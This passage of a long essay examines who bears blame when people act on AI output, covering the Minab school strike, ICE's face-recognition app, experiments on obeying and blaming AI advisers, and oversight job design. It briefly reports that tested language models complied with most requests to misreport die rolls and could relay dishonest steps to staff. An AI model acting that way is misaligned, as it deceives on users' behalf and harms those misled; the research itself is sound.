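Maven recommended the school as a target, but people had supplied the wrong label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame humans for that reason. Reviewers with an outdated record had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite photographs, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, writes that the internal report also denied that the technology had caused the misidentification and called it a "human error in wartime".

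That can be consistent with what officials told Bloomberg, that staff had relied too much on AI, because a human error can start the process and misplaced trust in software can let it continue. The officials said that some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it was not clear why they thought it would. Someone who believes the software has checked a record has a reason not to check it themselves. In the usual picture of automation bias, people accept a wrong answer from a machine, but these users seem to have relied on Maven for checks that nobody had assigned to it.

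Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that an automatic check was possible before the strike, but they do not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one. American courts generally refuse to treat a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence.

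One statistic often quoted against Maven is not relevant to Minab. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed Maven identifying about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures are old and measure object recognition in images, and no account of Minab reports that Maven mistook an image of a playground for a barracks.

It is also hard to know whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the wrong location for the intended target and its databases did not show the embassy's new location. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had checked. He thinks AI can make the same error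 happen faster.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. One disaster is not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the other strikes hit the wrong target. Lewis likewise says the military cannot tell whether its tools help if it does not assess the results.

### Recklessness in a chain of people

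In September 2026 the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey quotes the mission's view that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission said the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gabor Rona, in Lawfare's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly.

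The finding attributes awareness to a state, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware. The analyst who noted the changes in 2019 knew about the site but not about any plan to attack it. The people who warned about old intelligence knew that the records were unreliable and tried to have them checked. The planners who put Minab on the list may have known about neither the changes nor the unreliable records. Their combined knowledge might show that the state was reckless, but it does not make any of them guilty. If the CNN report is right, the most likely suspects are the senior officials who received general warnings and went ahead anyway.

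The staff below them could mostly plead a mistake of fact, because they thought they were attacking a Guard facility. An order to do that in a war is not manifestly illegal, and the crew that launches a cruise missile works from coordinates without seeing the building. No account mentions an order to accept Maven's output without checking, so the operators have a weaker claim than the Lavender officers to have been obeying the institution. They were encouraged to rely on AI, worked under great time pressure and had very few specialists to consult. None of that is a defence to a crime, but it is relevant to whether they were negligent.

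Lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* accepts that the attack broke the law of war, but argues that an individual cannot be convicted of a war crime for an error or a failure to take precautions. It adds that Iran endangered the pupils by putting a school beside a military complex. That may be a fair criticism of Iran, but Amnesty International UK found that guided weapons had struck the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the adjacent compound.

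Another analysis in Lawfare argues that American politicians' description of the strike as a mistake does not remove responsibility if US forces failed to keep their lists of protected sites up to date. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that the military probably violated its duty of precaution if it relied on flawed AI output without trying to confirm the target visually. It also warns that people have less incentive to prevent mistakes when responsibility is spread among many of them.

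The published evidence strongly supports the claim that the United States failed to verify its target, because the playground was visible in satellite images and the school had an online presence. The case against any individual for a war crime is weak unless the inquiry names someone who knew of the risk. An international trial is also unlikely, since neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

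American military law offers an easier route to prosecution. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), as quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), recommends Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the accused had a duty and culpably neglected it, not that they intended to hit a school.

However, this offence best fits someone with a small, well-defined duty, such as keeping a record current. Prosecutors would find it harder to charge a general who cut the time for review, or an official who cut the civilian-harm teams, with neglecting a specific task. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and no one went to prison. A similar result for Minab would punish the people who worked most closely with the database, but not those who made the decisions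 about speed and staffing.

So far nobody has publicly answered for the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) discusses American accountability under the law of war. Until the inquiry is public, outsiders depend on accounts from a company defending its product, an Iranian government with obvious reasons to emphasise American guilt, and officials who may be protecting themselves or their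 departments.

### A face scan against a birth certificate

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people and check whether they may legally be in the country. An officer points the phone at someone's face, the app searches government databases for a match, and the officer decides whether to detain the person. People cannot opt out of the scan. All of this can happen on the street, but an officer who has stopped someone usually has time to look at documents or make a call.

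404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The main public source for this is Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman who described what ICE officials had told his committee. In his account, an officer *may* ignore evidence of citizenship if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. Thompson is a critic of ICE, and a written instruction to officers would be better evidence than his summary. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, has defended the app as lawful.

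Other parts of the same department are more careful. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and 24 other organisations pointed out in a letter to the department's privacy chief that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, does not treat a match as definitive. If there is a problem with a match, CBP checks federal identity documents. A 2023 DHS directive also bars officials from using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement action. The organisations asked whether the directive was still in force. They are campaigning against the app, but their argument rests largely on the department's own documents.

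During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, officials scanned a detained woman's face and the app returned two different names, both wrong. A CBP official testified to this, which makes it stronger evidence than most leaks, although a single case cannot show how often the app fails. In its letter, EPIC also mentions an American citizen whom ICE wrongly considered deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity", but does not say whether officials had used Mobile Fortify.

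Searching a large database is more likely to produce a false match than comparing a face with one passport photograph. The app reportedly draws on about 200 million images. If it confused two strangers once in a billion comparisons, a rate invented for illustration, someone who is not in the database would still have an 18% chance of matching at least one person in it. ICE has not published how often the app makes such errors in the field.

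A birth certificate has no photograph, and someone could carry another person's, so it is sensible not to treat one as conclusive. That is a reason to make further checks, but it does not show that the face match is right.

ICE's reported guidance gives an officer little excuse. If the agency only permits officers to trust the app over a document, an officer who does so is not obeying an order, because they were free to believe the document. The officer could better argue that the agency misled them about the law, like someone who relied on an official's advice. The 2023 directive weakens that argument if it still applies, since the officer would then have had two conflicting answers from the same department.

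An officer holding a birth certificate also knows more than the Lavender analysts did, because the document is evidence against the particular match. In the Oregon case, the screen showed two names for the same woman, and anyone could see without technical knowledge that at least one was wrong. An instruction to detain her on the second scan alone would be close to manifestly illegal, but a general instruction to treat matches as reliable would not, because its fault appears only when the evidence conflicts.

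Most litigation has challenged the practice itself. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued over federal immigration operations in the state, including face scans with Mobile Fortify. Such a suit can stop officers from using the app, but it does not decide whether a particular officer was at fault for an arrest.

It is hard to get a court to decide that. Osorio could sue the detective in Kentucky because a federal statute allows claims against state and local officials who violate the Constitution. No equivalent statute covers federal officers, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a case about a Border Patrol agent, the Supreme Court made it very difficult to bring such claims against them without a statute. Someone ICE wrongly arrests can still seek compensation from the government for false arrest. If that claim succeeds, the government pays as the app's deployer, and the court may not have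 to decide whether the officer had good reason to believe the app.

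## Experiments on obeying AI and on blaming those who obey

An officer who follows a program's instruction usually also has a commander, a deadline and a career to protect, so it is hard to tell how much the program influenced the decision. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same instruction and vary only its source. They can also describe one wrongful act to hundreds of people and ask how much they blame the person who did it. The results are evidence about how hard people find it to refuse a machine and whether the public would forgive those who obey.

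### An unfair pay cut

In four online experiments, leadership researchers gave 1,701 people an unethical instruction from either a human or an AI supervisor. In the first, 491 participants played a personnel officer at a company that had to cut pay. They proposed a cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old and a salary of $38,500. Their supervisor then told them that single parents miss more work, so the cut should be $4,151. The supervisor was a senior specialist called Alex Davie for some participants and a program called CompNet for the rest. In both cases, the supervisor controlled the participant's evaluations, promotions and pay rises. Participants then gave a final figure.

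The researchers measured how far each participant moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's. Someone who first proposed $1,000 and ended at $2,000 would score 0.32, or about a third of the way. The average was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. This difference is small (Cohen's d = 0.24). A randomly chosen participant with the human supervisor would have obeyed more than a randomly chosen one with the AI only about 57% of the time. The AI still moved participants, on average, about a quarter of the way towards punishing someone for being a single parent.

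In the last experiment, which used real money, participants recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner they had briefly met in a chat. The researchers falsely described the partner as an unemployed single parent. A human or AI supervisor told participants to give 8 cents, and they again followed the human more than the AI (0.40 versus 0.29).

The researchers thought people obeyed the AI less because they see less of a mind in a machine, meaning less ability to plan and to feel. When the researchers described the human boss as poor at both, obedience fell from 0.42 to 0.26, about the same as for the AI. But a boss who plans poorly also sounds incompetent, which is reason enough to ignore one. And when the researchers gave the AI a human voice and said it could feel emotions, participants saw more of a mind in it but obeyed it no more.

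In an exploratory analysis, the gap was largest among people who said they usually follow their superiors without objecting, who obeyed the AI much less than the human. If this result holds up, a habit of obeying people does not simply transfer to software. To obey an AI with the "instinctive obedience" that Vallini describes in soldiers, operators would have to acquire that habit separately, through the routine of the job.

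### People ignore an AI's good advice too

These participants might have resisted the AI because the instruction went against their conscience. If so, they should be willing to follow a kind one. Xu, Zhao and Yu (*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, 2024) tested this in six experiments with 1,642 people, including those in pilot tests. A human or AI manager recommended, for example, that participants volunteer for 416 hours a year or give 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a colleague with a sick child.

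People followed the AI less here as well. On the same measure as before, they went 0.72 of the way towards the human manager's figure for the sick child and 0.47 of the way towards the AI's. The other direct comparisons gave effects of similar size (d = 0.30 to 0.37). People therefore resist an AI boss even when it asks them to be generous, so conscience cannot be the main reason they resist it.

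Xu and colleagues think people worry less about being judged by a machine than by a person. To test this, they told some participants that the manager would include the donation in a report on them, and told others that it would not count. Average compliance was 0.61 when the donation counted and 0.26 when it did not. Participants complied less with the AI manager than with the human one only when the donation counted, and even then their average compliance with the AI was 0.50, about twice the overall average when it did not count.

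The prospect of being assessed therefore mattered more than whether the boss was human. This fits the idea that a machine's power to coerce comes from whoever sets the penalties. A deployer who records every override in a performance file may get considerable obedience without giving any orders or doing anything close to what the law counts as duress.

Both sets of experiments are also dated. They used only a name, a description and a scripted message in place of a working AI supervisor. In the last experiment by Xu and colleagues, a program that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie" scored 0.62, against 0.42 for one described as an algorithm and 0.72 for a human. Most chatbots now talk like Archie, so the gap between AI and human supervisors may well have shrunk.

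### Cadets and a robot adviser

Military cadets who had worked with a machine for months showed no such gap. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, assigned 62 American cadets to train in a simulated command centre with either a human adviser or a robot with a human-like face. After three months, each cadet faced an imaginary war and had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians would die. The total death toll would be about 4 million if they saved all the soldiers at the civilians' expense and 6 million if they saved all the civilians.

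The adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians. In response, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of them returned to their original answer.

The two rates were nearly identical, but with so few cadets the true difference could be around 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group without an adviser, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The second reversal suggests that the advice had not persuaded them very deeply, or that they were trying to give the answers the researchers seemed to want. Still, the study is closer to military work than a questionnaire about pay, and it does not support the idea that soldiers will discount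 moral advice because it comes from a machine.

### When the machine supplies the facts

The participants in the pay experiment had all the information they needed, including the unfair reason for the cut, which the supervisor stated. But many operators cannot tell whether the machine is right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants looked at ambiguous images and decided whether each showed enemies or civilians. A machine then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the machine's feedback was random. They often changed their first answer when the machine disagreed, even though the researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

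People thus seem more willing to accept factual claims from a machine than judgments about what they ought to do. The law also more readily excuses trust in a machine's factual claims, because a mistake of fact is a much better defence than a mistaken view of what is right.

Many studies have examined automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors if correcting them took extra effort or if they had a higher opinion of AI. Automation bias also affects trained professionals. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians saw visual explanations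 of the AI's reasoning.

Such errors are easy to overcount, because a person who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software that helps doctors read tissue samples, describes a stricter measure. Researchers first ask for an unaided judgement, then count only the cases in which someone switched from the right answer to the machine's wrong one. A court could use the same distinction. A nurse who wrote down the correct dose before switching to the program's wrong one has much better evidence that the program misled her than a nurse who never formed a view.

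The paper also reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. That weakens the argument that rushed operators should be excused because haste makes them trust the machine more. But they can still argue that they had no time to check, since an analyst with 20 seconds cannot open a second source, however sceptical they are.

### What happens when the machine can argue

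The AI supervisors in the older experiments delivered a single message and could not answer an objection, whereas current systems can do so very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders over almost 19,000 conversations. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy questions in a text chat. The debaters had chosen the questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

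Coaching did not help the debaters significantly. After coaching, they matched the AI only when researchers limited it to human typing speeds and short messages, so its advantage apparently came from how much information it could supply. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

None of these systems had any authority over the people they persuaded. If the pay experiment were repeated with an AI supervisor that could discuss the decision at length, the human boss's small advantage might disappear or reverse. This is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask anyone to do something wrong, and people may resist acting against their conscience more than they resist changing their opinion on a policy.

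The finding also matters more for jobs that involve talking with an AI, because the conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A benefits clerk who consults a chatbot all day has plenty of time to hear its arguments, whereas an officer who approves names from a list does not converse with one.

More persuasive machines could therefore lead to more obedience without giving those who obey a better excuse. If a chatbot convinces a clerk that a rule allows her to reject disabled applicants, she has made a mistake of law, which courts seldom accept as an excuse. That strictness will look less fair if the tool her employer provides for checking the rules is also the most persuasive source of the wrong answer.

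### Feeling less like the author of an act

People who follow orders often say that their actions did not feel like their own. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tried to measure this without relying on what people say. Volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who pressed a key to give painful electric shocks, and a victim who received them. When people feel that they have caused something, they tend to judge the delay between their action and its result as shorter than it was, so the researchers used these judgements to estimate each volunteer's sense of agency. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when the commander ordered them to give shocks than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders than when they pressed the key themselves, so an order may leave nobody feeling fully responsible.

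The agents could still have refused, so their weaker feeling of control does not show that they had less control. At most, the result supports the Leipzig judges' decision to treat a habit of obedience as grounds for a lighter sentence. The commanders were also all human, and an obvious next experiment would use a program instead. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026), an introduction to research on the subject, still treats responsibility alongside autonomous systems as needing careful examination.

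### How much does bad advice excuse?

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people punish real wrongdoers at their own expense. The wrongdoing was mild, since decision-makers could either take 100 points for themselves and leave nothing for a climate charity, or take 60 and leave it 40. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the decision-makers' choices. Each judge could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker.

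| What the selfish person had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whoever gave it. In legal terms, the judges treated bad advice as mitigation rather than an excuse. They also punished people more for ignoring good advice. Lawyer A was in much the same position, having sent a letter to court minutes after a program suggested checking it.

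The study had enough participants to make its finding of similar punishment for following human and AI advice fairly convincing. Any difference in punishment is probably less than a third of a point. But the judges held people slightly more responsible for following selfish advice when it came from an AI. On a scale from 0 (only the decision-maker is responsible) to 100 (only the adviser is), the average was 36 for AI advice and 38 for human advice.

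Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons why this did not affect punishment. A two-point difference may be too small to be worth paying for, and the judges could punish only the decision-maker, so they may have given the adviser little attention. It may also have mattered that the judges were told the AI predicts the next word, much like predictive text on a phone. Few people would feel excused by predictive text, and a description of a modern AI agent might have produced a different result.

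### Beside a machine, the human looks more responsible

A second group of experiments found a larger shift of responsibility towards the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people about a person who handled bank loans in a team with either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit found that the team had made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

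Participants gave the human between 7 and 14 percentage points more of the responsibility when the other team member was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves. In the first experiment, they imagined being on the team and took 48% of the responsibility when working with an AI, compared with 41% when working with a colleague. The effects ranged from small to fairly large (d = 0.24 to 0.71), and it made no difference whether the mistake was grave or only a filing error.

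Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. They suggest that people see the AI as working within limits set by others, and so assume that the human had the real choice. Participants who saw a bigger difference in autonomy assigned more responsibility to the human, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the researchers only measured these beliefs rather than varying them, so participants' judgments of responsibility could partly have shaped their beliefs about autonomy. How much mind participants saw in the AI did not explain the effect.

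In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, participants blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans. Together with the loan experiments, this suggests that adding a machine leaves the total blame about the same, but the human member gets more of it. Critics fear this outcome when they say that operators serve as scapegoats.

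### Who chose the crime?

People do sometimes blame the machine more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which a human and an AI together hacked into bank accounts. The stories differed in who gave the instruction and who decided on the crime. Participants rated the human's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100, so the two ratings do not have to add up to 100.

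| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack the banks | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

The third story comes closest to the case of an operator who follows a machine's instruction. Participants gave the human who obeyed an AI 87 points of blame, against 94 for the human who thought of the crime alone. If the comparison is sound, an explicit instruction from an AI reduced the blame by only about seven points. An AI that obeyed the same instruction from a human got 47, so people apparently excuse a machine for following orders much more readily than they excuse a person.

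The experiment included no story in which one human instructs another, so we cannot learn from it whether a human's order would have excused the hacker any better. Hacking a bank is also obviously a crime, so the story covers only the equivalent of a manifestly illegal order. Participants might be more forgiving of someone who obeyed an instruction that looked lawful.

In two further experiments, Carro and Lagnado varied the description of who or what contributed to the crime. In one, they added a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants then blamed the user less if the user had asked only for money, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In the other, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked for money dropped from 50 to 28, although that user had done the same thing. A company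 could exploit this, since it decides how many separate parts its system appears to have.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The three teams' results look inconsistent. Leib and colleagues found that AI advice and human advice reduce punishment equally. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people blame a human more when a machine is also involved, while Carro and Lagnado found that people sometimes blame the machine more than the human.

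Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what participants knew. Those who judged the selfish decision-makers could see who had made the choice, so the adviser's identity made little difference to their judgments. In the bank loan experiment, participants didn't know who had made the mistake, and the teams differed only in whether one member was a machine, so participants guessed that the human had been in charge. In the hacking stories, participants put most of the blame on the AI only when it had clearly chosen the crime itself.

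In all three, people seem to blame whoever they think had the choice. That will usually appear to be the operator who clicks "approve", because the click is visible and the decisions about thresholds, quotas and review times are not. None of these experiments told participants that the human had only seconds to decide, could not see the evidence or would lose shifts for refusing. The best argument for a wider excuse depends on these facts, and whether they would change people's judgement remains untested.

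### When people tell machines to cheat

The person who sets the goal can also use the machine to avoid feeling or looking responsible. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported on their behalf, about 75% were honest. When they trained the machine by choosing example data, about half were. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were.

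The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. Many of the human agents refused outright to cheat, although they lost money by refusing. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests to cheat, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. The exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, because these models are old and an explicit ban on misreporting reduced their compliance.

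Setting a goal on a dial is the more lasting worry, because a manager who tells a system to reduce benefit payments never has to mention rejecting valid claims. The system can work out that step and pass it to a clerk as an instruction. The manager may not feel dishonest, and if the hacking stories are a guide, observers will blame the manager less because the goal sounded harmless. The clerk, who receives the specific instruction, appears to make most of the choice. Responsibility laundering, or arranging a decision so that the blame falls on a machine or on someone without real control, may not require a deliberate plan.

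The human agents' refusals are also a reason to keep people in such jobs. People offer some protection that the tested models mostly lacked, but only if those people can tell that the instruction is dishonest.

### From blame to law

The stakes in these experiments were low. The reduction in punishment for someone who followed selfish advice was worth about 13 pence. Most participants were online volunteers who spent a few minutes imagining a boss, a colleague or a crime. It is hard to say which way this biases the results on obedience. A real boss can dismiss people, which should increase obedience, but a real victim might make people more reluctant to obey.

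The results on blame have a different limitation. Participants read stories that state what happened, while jurors have to work that out from conflicting evidence, usually after hearing both sides and discussing the case for hours. Jurors also get instructions on the law, which can exclude considerations that people filling in a questionnaire would naturally take into account.

Even a perfect measure of public opinion would not settle who deserves an excuse. Public opinion still matters in practice, because juries apply the law, voters influence it, and a rule that most people consider outrageous may not last. But people also blame the AI itself, which no court can punish. In a civil case that divides fault by percentage, the victim cannot recover damages for any share that jurors mentally assign to the software unless the law makes the deployer or developer liable for it.

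The public can also be wrong about who had a choice. If the mere presence of a machine leads people to assume that the human was in control, a jury may convict an operator who had almost no control. A judge could reduce that risk by asking jurors to decide what the operator could see, how much time the operator had and what would have happened after a refusal, before they decide how much the operator was to blame.

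## Designing oversight roles that cannot be used to shift blame

People tend to blame whoever clicked "approve", so an organisation can protect itself by giving an employee that button and very little real control. The employee can in turn blame the machine. Both are forms of responsibility laundering, and how well they work depends largely on how the organisation designs the employee's job.

### Blame in two directions

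Suppose an agency wrongly stops a woman's disability benefit. When she complains, the clerk says the computer made the decision, but the agency tells a journalist that the computer only advises and a trained clerk makes every decision. Anyone who believes both answers will conclude that nobody made the decision to stop her benefit.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar case at Austria's public employment service. The service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get, and praised it as objective and precise. When critics raised concerns, the service called the same algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review.

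After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief and the three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated better, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system. Green therefore holds those leaders and the companies more responsible than the detective.

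*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts that if a medical chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for a patient, people will blame the nurse whose job is to catch such errors, while the company that supplied the chatbot disclaims responsibility.

### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

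One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had cut corners on testing and ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

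Safety certificates can also shift blame to operators. Under US standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after its pilots lost control during such a handover. Elish argues that because the autopilot had met its standard, only the pilots could be found at fault.

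Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both the press and the lawsuits blamed the technology or its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the software. By contrast, the physicists in Panama, whom a court convicted, could have recalculated the doses by hand.

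Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. An operator with limited control may still have had enough to prevent the harm, and one who ignored a clear warning is not a moral crumple zone just because the employer was also at fault.

### Does human review make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thinks all three approaches share two flaws.

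People are bad at overseeing AI systems. Police in London thought a live face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges reject the advice of programs that predict reoffending, they often do so to jail people the program would release. Many judges have also been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

The second flaw is that a promise of human review makes a bad tool look safe. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from one of these programs, COMPAS, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose unless it can change a sentence, and that the court should therefore have asked whether the score was good enough to do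 so.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval before using it. If a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

A later experiment by the European Commission's research centre supports the first criticism. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were not simply rubber-stamping it, but they were no more likely to reject advice from the biased AI than from the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that in interviews, participants often put their company's interests before fairness.

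Other results are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the candidates an AI recommended to recruiters with those the recruiters then clicked on or contacted. On a measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 and the recruiters' choices from them scored 0.791. Searching by hand scored 0.813. Recruiters who did both produced the fairest lists, possibly because they could look for other candidates instead of only accepting or rejecting the AI's. Green also mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of its algorithm's errors.

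Human review sometimes works, and a deployer should have to show that it works in the particular job. Even where it does, leaders can still use the reviewer to avoid answering for their choice of tool, which is Green's second criticism. But public approval of a tool cannot replace the reviewer, because a panel that approves a benefits program will not notice that one claimant's file contains somebody else's bank statements.

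### Three hundred cases in a shift

Suppose a clerk reviews a tool's recommendations to stop people's benefits. The clerk has 300 cases in an eight-hour shift, or 96 seconds for each without a break. The tool is wrong in 5% of them, which is 15 cases. Managers cap overrides at 2%, so the clerk may reject only six. Even a clerk who spots every error must approve at least nine wrong recommendations to stay within the cap.

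The cap puts this perfect clerk in a worse legal position than a careless one who approves everything unread. The careless clerk might still plead mistake, but the perfect clerk cannot, because the perfect clerk knows that nine people are about to lose money they are entitled to.

The clerk therefore needs the third option of leaving the nine cases undecided and reporting that the cap has been reached. Managers who then insist on approval also know about the errors, and a court could use the report as evidence that they knew.

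Real clerks also need time. Suppose a proper check takes eight minutes and always reveals an error. The clerk can then check 60 cases in a shift. If the clerk picks them at random and approves the rest unread, the average results are as follows:

| Cases per shift | Override cap | Wrong recommendations | Errors the clerk finds | Wrong cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% (six cases) | 15 | 3 | 12 |
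| 300 | None | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 60 | 2% (one case) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the cap alone achieves almost nothing, because a clerk with 300 cases rarely finds more than six errors. Reducing the caseload alone lets the clerk find every error but correct only one in three. The agency has to do both, and it then needs five clerks to do the work that one used to do. If it cannot afford them, it should not claim that a person decides every case.

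Improving the job in these ways also makes the operator more responsible. With 300 cases, whoever set the caseload is mostly to blame for the unread approvals, although the clerk should not have signed them as reviewed. With 60 cases and a cap, whoever set the cap is mainly to blame for the two known errors. With 60 cases and no cap, a clerk who approves a wrong case without looking has no good excuse.

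If every decision letter names the clerk, claimants will blame the clerk for all 12 errors. The agency could instead record the 240 unread cases as automated decisions and name the manager who chose the caseload. This would not change who was at fault, but claimants would know whom to question, and the manager would have a reason to fix the problem. But if the agency names a junior manager who cannot change the caseload, it has only created another crumple zone.

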